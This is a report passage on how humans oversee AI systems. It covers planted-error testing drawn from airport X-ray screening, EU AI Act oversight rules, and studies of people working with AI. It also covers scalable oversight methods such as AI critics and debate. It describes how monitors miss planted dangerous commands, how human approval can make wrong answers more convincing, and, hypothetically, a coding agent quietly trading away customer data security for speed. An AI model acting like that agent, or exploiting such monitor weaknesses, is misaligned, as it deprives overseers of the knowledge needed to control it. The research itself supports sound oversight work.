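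Many airports also use the results to decide who may keep working. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must take remedial training and pass a test before they can return to screening. TIP thus gives screeners practice, rechecks their skills and lets airports withdraw their permission to work.

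Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added planted Ts, with feedback after each one, the students found more of the ordinary Ts. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the share found rose from 68% to 76%.

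The students hardly ever reported a letter that was not there, with or without the planted targets. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that sensitivity (d′) improved, but on its own it is weak evidence. If false alarms started at 1%, the students could have made the same gain just by becoming more willing to report a target, and false alarms would have risen only to about 2%, which is hard to detect. But eye tracking supports their interpretation, because the students looked at the right place on the screen more often with planted targets.

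The benefit was also limited to the kind of target planted. When students were looking for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. They had learned to look first at shapes that resembled it. This matches the simulator experiments, in which practice protected people only against the kinds of failure it included. In a final experiment, Becker and colleagues found signs that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

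It is much harder to establish whether TIP helps screeners catch real weapons, because a missed weapon usually leaves no record. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictitious threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, the share of real weapons they catch may be far below 88%.

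TIP also depends on someone using the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that American airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database in any of the years it examined, so the Transportation Security Administration could make only limited use of them to improve training. GAO's *Aviation Security* also reports that government testers who tried to get past checkpoints undetected in 2017 found deficiencies in how screeners performed. These findings show why an organisation needs other tests besides the planted images, although they do not show that TIP is useless, because screeners might have done worse without it.

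### Planted errors for AI overseers

The method of planting errors would suit many human overseers of AI. Anthropic has already used it in its coding study, by planting dangerous commands. A hospital could mix old scans into a radiologist's workload, each showing a confirmed bleed but wrongly marked clear by the software. As in that study, the hospital would have to make sure that a planted error could do no harm if missed.

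Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the planted errors must resemble the ones the current system makes. A programmer trained on errors from last year's model would learn to look for that model's mistakes. She might even pay less attention to new ones, although the students in the experiment did not become reliably worse at finding the letter that was never planted.

Planting errors also has a drawback that airports may notice less. It makes errors seem more common than they are, so an overseer will tend to reject more outputs, including correct ones. The overseer in the earlier calculations has a d′ of about 2.5 and supervises a system that is wrong 1% of the time. If she sets her threshold perfectly for that error rate, then in 10,000 outputs she catches 27 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 10 correct outputs. Adding one planted error for every ten real outputs would make about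 10% of what she sees wrong. If she adjusts her threshold to that rate, she catches 64 of the 100 real errors but overrides about 165 correct outputs.

She has caught 37 more errors but also made about 155 more wrong overrides. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile in this example only if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override. That is probably true of brain scans and dangerous commands, but not of every job. The organisation can reduce the number of wrong overrides by planting fewer errors, or by having a second reviewer check whatever she rejects. The trade-off would also improve if planted errors raised her d′, as they seem to have done for the students.

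An organisation that tests an overseer with planted errors also has to include outputs it knows to be correct and record how often she rejects them. Long queues would soon expose an airport screener who flagged every bag, but an overseer who rejects too many correct outputs may go unnoticed.

Judging one overseer fairly would take many planted errors. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 has a hit rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. An overseer whose system changes every three months would have to face more than one planted error each working day to reach 100 before the next version arrives.

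### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires overseers of AI systems to be competent. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's duties and postponed others. The table gives the relevant rules as amended. "Providers" develop AI systems and "deployers" use them in their work.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
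|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff | Since February 2025, with the new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

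The earlier date for high-risk systems covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, hiring and criminal proceedings. The later date covers products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the Omnibus delayed these duties by 16 and 12 months. One reason it gives is that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

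Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A privately run hospital could therefore use an older, unchanged tool for years without being subject to the Act's rules on competent oversight.

Article 4 used to require companies to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", as far as they could. Under the new text, they must only support its development and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The reason given in the regulation is that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. The regulation also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

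According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's member governments wanted a purely voluntary approach and the European Parliament wanted a more demanding one. The firm calls the compromise a "binding obligation of means", meaning that companies must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result.

The change probably matters less for oversight than it seems, because the old text did not define a sufficient level or require a test, and there is little evidence that general AI literacy courses make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The delay to Article 26(2) matters more, because that rule concerns the people who do the checking.

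The Act also treats the three overseers from the start of this report differently. The radiologist's tool is a medical device, so the high-risk duties will probably apply to it from August 2028. Aviation has its own safety law, and the Omnibus requires EU bodies to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new aviation rules about AI. The programmer's coding agent is generally not high-risk, so only the weakened Article 4 covers her training, even though her system changes the fastest of the three.

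### Whether a duty of awareness is enforceable

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce.

One difficulty is that awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove. A court could look instead at whether automation bias occurred, but a single bad decision rarely proves that, because the overseer may have been careless or reached the wrong conclusion independently. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating an overseer's work this way after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive.

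A court would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of software that helps choose job candidates treats selection as fair if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest. If the employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the selection fails this test. The overseer might still have good reason to consider it fair, and European discrimination law does not rely on a fixed percentage. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, it is hard to show that the overseer was biased in accepting it.

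Article 14 also places the duty on providers alone, though deployers should at least share it. Providers control the system's design and instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Providers may respond to the duty by adding a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI. They may also design the system to encourage overseers to reject too many of its outputs, which would protect the provider but harm the people affected by the decisions.

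Even so, Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty can have some force. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they reject the view that providers need only tell people about the bias, whether or not this makes any difference. They also argue that the competence and training required by Article 26(2) should include awareness of automation bias, which would extend the duty to deployers. Experts could then examine the conditions in which overseers work. For example, if records show that an overseer approved every case within a few seconds, she probably did not examine them properly.

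They proposed that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Companies would then have to use measures that the evidence supports, and the requirement would change as the evidence did. They proposed this partly because they thought the Act itself was unlikely to change soon. The Omnibus changed the Act the following year, but not on this point.

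Their doubts about awareness fit the simulator experiments. Students whom Skitka had told about automation bias still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. Those students would have met a legal requirement that overseers be aware of the bias. It would be more useful to require deployers to show how well their overseers catch errors.

Planted errors could provide much of the evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier find lacking, because they produce many decisions whose right answer is known in advance. To tell automation bias from a lack of expertise, the deployer could give some overseers the same cases without the AI's output. If those overseers spot the problem and the others miss it, automation bias is probably the cause. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement in this way might be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would demand anything so costly.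 Testing would cost less if it were part of normal work, as TIP is. Planted errors would not help with disputes about fairness, where there is no agreed right answer.

### What a certificate for AI overseers would have to test

A pilot's type rating stays useful because airliners change slowly, but the aviation system has still failed to keep up with an important change. When Boeing introduced the 737 MAX in 2017, pilots of the previous 737 could fly it on their existing type rating after a short computer-based course. The course did not mention a new system they would have to supervise, which could push the nose down automatically. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The US regulator later required simulator training for all pilots of the aircraft.

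An AI model may change that much several times a year. If a coding agent gets a new model every three to six months, a ten-year certificate like ABIM's would outlast 20 to 40 of them. Certifying different kinds of competence separately would make more sense. A radiologist's medical qualification already covers her task expertise. Her knowledge of a particular tool needs its own certificate, which should expire when the tool changes in ways that matter, however recently she passed.

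Before anyone relies on an updated AI system, the organisation could run it on past cases with known answers to decide whether overseers need a new test. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. If these resemble the old version's mistakes, existing certificates can remain valid. Otherwise, the organisation can use the new mistakes to write a realistic test. It would not need an expensive simulator like those engineers build and maintain for aviation, because it can copy the real system and test people on its real errors.

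For the certificate to mean much, the test itself would have to resemble the job:

- It should mix right and wrong outputs from the version now in use, including errors that look plausible, so that examiners can calculate d′ as well as the hit rate.
- Overseers should have about as much time for each output as they have at work. Someone who does well with ten minutes per answer may miss nearly everything with 15 seconds.
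- Part of the test should take place without the system, to find out whether the overseer is losing task expertise.
- It should include problems that the system failed to flag, and a few kinds of failure that the course did not cover.

For very reliable systems, such a test would have to be long. If 1% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an overseer who catches 80% of errors improves the result only if she overrides fewer than about 0.8% of correct outputs. To show with 95% confidence that her rate is below that, she would have to judge about 370 correct outputs without rejecting any. At five minutes each, that would take about 31 hours. An organisation could spread the test over several months of normal work, but the next version of the system might be released before she finished.

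ABIM's quarterly questions are a better model than its old exam because examiners can replace the questions whenever the system changes, and each result adds to a running record. Someone has to act on that record, though. A hospital can take a radiologist off a tool if she keeps missing its errors. But a programmer who supervises a coding agent has no licence to lose, and few employers would take away her agent because she approved a planted bug.

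All of these tests also depend on an answer key. Examiners can often check a reading of a brain scan against later scans and the patient's condition, and they can check a program by testing it further. If a system outperforms every available expert and no later evidence shows whether it was right, examiners cannot tell which of its outputs an overseer should have rejected.

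## What experts still add when the system outperforms them

Once a system does a task better than any available expert, it is unclear why anyone should let an expert correct it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human involvement has often lowered performance when the AI was better than the human. People may reject a correct answer because they do not understand it, accept a wrong one because the system seems authoritative, or interfere with work the system does better. The strong version of the claim is that an overseer's corrections then do more harm than good, and that her expertise in the task no longer helps her supervise.

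Researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts, according to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024). An expert who does worse than the system on average can still be useful as a checker, because she may recognise some of its mistakes. By the break-even condition, her corrections help if she is sufficiently more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one.

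### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, is measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

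The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
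| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, an overseer who falls behind the system will make more mistakes and be worse at recognising them. This is still a hypothesis, since the hotel-review and bird tasks they compare differ in many ways besides how good people are at them.

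The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores is probably due partly to luck. That is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation. A more important limit is that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. The review is therefore good evidence that giving the weaker party the final decision reduces accuracy, but it provides little evidence about other ways to use an expert. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

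Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the same 74 papers and found somewhat better results where participants learned the right answer afterwards. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. The comparisons are between different studies, so something else may explain the pattern, but it makes sense that people need feedback to learn where a system fails.

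Most of the AI in the 2024 review was not generative. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyze newer experiments, all with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without outliers, the loss was 0.20. The figures from the two reviews are too uncertain to show whether the loss has grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

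### Doctors and medical models

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for the doctors who could consult it. The model's advantage over unaided doctors is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 percentage points, because it answered only six cases, three times each. The researchers had also refined its prompt, while the doctors wrote their own. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test whether the doctors prompted badly or dismissed correct suggestions.

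*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 customised to work with them on diagnoses. The 70 participants scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on how they worked with it. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not reliably higher than the clinicians' scores with its help. Better design apparently recovered much of the benefit that Goh's doctors had missed, but the trial found no sign that clinicians improved on the AI working alone.

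Other medical studies have had similar results. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study with five cases, physicians averaged 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.8. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

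OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench study tested more directly whether experts can correct a stronger system. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations, scored using criteria that doctors wrote. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working without AI scored lower than even the September 2024 models. Yet doctors who edited those models' answers improved them. The doctors could therefore correct work that was better than what they could produce alone, which contradicts the strong form of the claim.

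By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o from August 2024, and unedited answers from both o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored doctors. Doctors therefore had much less left to improve after only a few months. But these scores do not prove that doctors had nothing to correct, since the older models had outscored them too. The test may also favor AI, because doctors do not normally answer patients in long chat messages.

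The gap remained in 2026 on a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when used in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts its scores for length because long answers can influence automated grading.

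OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it. But *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. If anything, that should have helped the doctors who were compared with the models.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that doctors rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above answers written by other doctors. Like the scores on HealthBench Professional, this result compares doctors' answers with a model's. Finding out whether doctors can still improve what the best models write would take another editing experiment.

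### When to automate and when to assist

An organisation can let a system decide some cases and have a person review the others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out which cases to assign to each. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

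For each AI estimate x of the probability that a statement is true, the method compares how often people would be right by following the AI with how often they are right when they see x and decide for themselves. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Someone who follows the AI is therefore right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If this is higher than V(x), the accuracy of people who decide for themselves, the system should decide, and otherwise a person should.

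| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved decisions when the AI was unsure and made them worse when it was confident. The best rule let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other cases to people. V also curves upwards, so people do better on average with an exact estimate than with a vaguer one. The best rule therefore shows them the AI's estimate whenever they decide.

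Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always adopt its answer. These participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how they treated the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it gave even odds, but this did little harm to their own judgement.

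Professionals may have a different problem from lay checkers. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, radiologists gave AI too little weight, though they did not overrate themselves. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found something similar among 372 Danish family doctors who assessed written cases of possible urinary infection. The doctors revised their assessments 41% less in response to an AI prediction than to an equally accurate dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. Training for such experts might focus on how accurate the system is, while lay checkers seem to need feedback on their own accuracy.

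Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements in a second experiment. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone. It omits the arrangement in which people saw a simplified estimate, which worked about as well as showing them the exact estimate.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
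| AI when confident; otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Nearly all the benefit came from sorting the cases. Showing people the AI's estimates on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was unsure about those cases, so its estimates gave people little information.

These results also show a limit on what training could achieve. The best statistical combination of people's assessments and the AI's estimates was right 75.3% of the time. Teaching participants to weigh the AI perfectly would have raised their accuracy by about two percentage points, and sorting the cases achieved most of that gain without any training. To do more, training would have had to improve people's own ability to tell true statements from false ones.

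The approach relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how the AI expresses it or which other cases it decides. This held up fairly well, since the first experiment predicted the accuracy of every arrangement in the second to within 1.6 points. It also let the researchers estimate what a better AI would change without recruiting anyone new. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web:

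| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final decision on every statement raises accuracy slightly with GPT-4o but lowers it by more than three points with the newer model. The best arrangement still leaves some cases to people, but they now add only about 0.4 points because they are barely more accurate than the AI on most of those cases.

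Even that estimate may be too high. It assumes that people would do as well on the statements GPT-5.6 Sol has trouble with as they did on those GPT-4o had trouble with, but the remaining statements are probably harder. The answer key is also too unreliable to measure such a small gain. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the newer model's answer differed from the key and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label.

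### Where a weaker judge still knows something

A system that is better on average may still be worse on a recognisable group of cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a way to find such groups. The method looks for cases that a set of algorithms cannot tell apart, then tests whether an expert can. If so, the expert's opinion contains information that none of those algorithms provides.

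Alur and colleagues compared eight algorithms with three radiologists who looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, about 30% of the total, and some of those patients did not have one. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group.

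That is true of the measure they used, which is a correlation between predictions and outcomes. Algorithms that give the same answer for everyone score zero on it. The result looks different if one counts the patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapse and 42 did not. If each radiologist had simply overruled the algorithms, the results would have been:

| | False alarms corrected, out of 42 | Real collapses dismissed, out of 106 | Change in correct diagnoses |
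|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Even in the group chosen to show their strengths, the radiologists would have added almost nothing by overruling the algorithms, and one would have done considerable harm. Missing a collapse is probably also worse than raising a false alarm. Five other radiologists determined the correct answers by majority vote, which may favor people who read scans the way radiologists do.

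The radiologists' opinions were still informative. The chance of a false alarm in this group was 28% overall, but 51% when the first radiologist saw no collapse. That is too low to justify dismissing the patient, but high enough to justify another test. Alur and colleagues' method uses expert opinion in roughly this way, to adjust a prediction rather than replace it. They prove that this improves on any algorithm in the set whenever the expert can tell apart cases that the algorithms cannot.

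In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time and the algorithm 72.2%, yet people's guesses still contained information that the algorithm's did not. The algorithm used only 33 simple features, such as the number of people in the photograph, so a modern model that can examine the whole image might leave less for people to add.

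In some studies with language models, too, combining people and AI worked better than using AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result may not hold for current ones. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups beat individual doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to have different weaknesses. In a mixed group, nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI, a decision that weaker judges seem to handle badly.

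### Facts the system does not have

An expert may also know things about a case that nobody has told the system. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if the record doesn't mention it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a test for this kind of knowledge, which checks whether a doctor's predictions can distinguish patients who do well from those who do badly when their records look almost the same. If so, she is using information that the records leave out. Alur and colleagues report that doctors used such information in emergency-room triage, even though algorithms often predict better than they do. An expert can pass the test even if her predictions are poor. For instance, she may exaggerate every risk but still be able to tell which patients are worse off.

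Most comparisons between doctors and language models remove the doctor's advantage of having information the model lacks. In Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians had already chosen which facts about each patient mattered and put them in a written summary, so the trial could not measure how well the model would have chosen them. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. An AI that outperforms a radiologist on scans may likewise have no information about the fall that sent the patient to hospital.

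But people do not always have the advantage in local knowledge. In OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, the judges found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than doctors to adapt its answer to local healthcare. A model can learn local facts that someone has written down, and an organisation can give it access to more records. The expert still has the advantage of knowing things nobody has recorded, though this will shrink if systems start to listen to consultations or watch the ward. Until then, the advantage depends on examining the patient in person, so a radiologist who sees only the scan has little of it.

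### Judging, noticing and deciding what to want

Overseers do at least three things that these experiments tend to treat as one. They judge whether an answer is right, notice when something may be wrong, and decide what the system should try to achieve.

A capability gap matters most when the overseer has to judge answers. The losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and the prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol both fit Bainbridge's argument that people whose judgement is worse than the machine's have no clear basis for checking it. If the answers are hard to check and the overseer has no tools to help her, more training in the task will help only while it can bring her close to the system's level. The medical results suggest that training may not be able to do this for long.

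Noticing a possible problem takes less skill, because the overseer does not need a better answer of her own. The first radiologist's doubts were worth following up, even though replacing the algorithms' diagnoses with hers would not have helped. A programmer can see that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder without being able to write the agent's code. She does need enough task expertise to know what normal work looks like, and the remaining errors may become harder to see as the system improves. But overseers' attention often fails before their expertise does. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the clearly dangerous commands planted for them, and Greek teachers left incorrect marks unchanged even with the correct answers in front of them.

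An organisation can use this ability by letting overseers ask for another test, a second opinion or more information from the patient, instead of limiting them to approving or overruling the system.

Choosing a goal depends least on who is more capable, because skill at reaching a goal does not determine which goal is right. A hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed bleed. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their conclusions cover only the aspects of performance researchers chose to measure, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out aims such as fairness. Changing the goal can also change the best design. In the fact-checking study, exact probabilities were best for accuracy, but a simple true-or-false recommendation would have been better at getting people to follow the AI.

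The Danish study shows why accuracy should not be the only goal. The doctors prescribed more antibiotics when the signal came from an AI, partly because they misjudged how informative its positive and negative results were. Someone has to weigh the benefit to patients who needed the drugs against the harm of giving them to patients who did not.

Experts can set a standard that they cannot meet themselves. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria on which models outscored doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, access to GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about how to manage a patient, many of which had no clear right answer. Experts had agreed beforehand on the rubric used to score those decisions. Medical expertise was therefore still essential for defining good care. But a few experts can write criteria that thousands of hospitals use,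 so this work will not keep every radiologist in practice.

A large enough capability gap can interfere with this role too. People often discover what they want by looking at what a plan would do, and they need some expertise to see its consequences. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a faster website, and the agent uses a method that stores customers' data less securely. She might not have agreed to that method if she had understood this. She is still the right person to decide how much security to give up for speed, but she cannot decide if she does not know that the agent has already made the choice.

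## Supervising with help from critics, debates and proof checkers

If a second program had pointed to the code that weakened her website's security, the programmer could probably have confirmed the problem, even if she would never have found it herself. Assisted oversight, which AI researchers usually call "scalable oversight", lets people supervise work they could not produce when checking it with help is much easier than doing it.

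### Scoring non-experts against experts

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure whether help works. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which takes those answers from experts. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. Non-experts then do the task with AI help, and the researchers score them against the experts' answers. If the non-experts come close, the same kind of help might let experts supervise a system that surpasses them. This is an extrapolation, because nobody would have the right answers to score those experts against.

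In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They offered a less encouraging explanation for the 2022 result, which is that many people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it takes no skill at judging the model's arguments.

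### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to review code. They paid people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. The critic wrote comments on code like this, and training rewarded the comments that people rated highly.

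The researchers then tested the critic on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters preferred its comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The human reviewers added little to the search for bugs, but they helped to reject false alarms. That task is easier because a comment that names a line and a fault gives the reviewer something specific to check, though the reviewer still needs to be able to read the code. A reviewer's preference for a comment is also weak evidence that the comment is right, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

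Later work shows that critics can be very uneven. Recchia and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve from scratch. Yet Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the professional testers it was supposed to help.

A critic also gives overseers a new way to miss errors. When it flags nothing, they have to remember that it sometimes fails, as the students in the simulators had to when their aid stayed silent. A programmer who reads only the flagged lines relies entirely on the critic to catch errors in the rest.

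### Debates before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a wrong argument, because the opposing model has an incentive to point it out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model read a story and debate a question about it over several rounds, each defending a different answer. The copies could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

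This is a large gain, but much of it probably came from the verified quotations, which gave judges a few facts that neither debater could fake. A radiologist listening to two models argue about a shadow on a scan can look at the scan, but has no program to check which model describes it accurately.

How good debate looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023), who used human debaters, found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more. But a judge who always follows such an adviser will be right only half the time, whereas someone who follows a good AI system will usually be right.

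A harder test for debate is to compare it with an adviser that argues for the answer it favours. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, using weak language models as judges, and found no consistent advantage for debate. Judges did better with debate when the adviser was wrong and worse when it was right, which could mean that debate mostly made them more suspicious. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of assisted oversight had beaten letting an adviser argue for the answer it favours.

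If a judge goes by the debate alone and is right 88% of the time, whichever side the system favours, her verdicts improve on the system's answers only if the system is right less than 88% of the time. When the system is more accurate than that, a verdict against it can still be useful as a reason to check its answer further rather than replace it.

### When judges already know what the AI thinks

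Judges in most debate experiments start out neutral, but an overseer usually knows which answer the system gave and that the system is generally good. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can still judge fairly with this knowledge, using questions about medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew anything about these subjects. The model answered three quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

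In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. Half also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate. A tutorial taught everyone how to cross-examine the model, for example by asking for specific facts first or asking about each answer separately.

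People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. The published results imply that they rejected about 38% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they needed a ratio above 3 to do better than copying it.

Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall difference (73% compared with 69%) could have been due to chance. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no reliable difference either.

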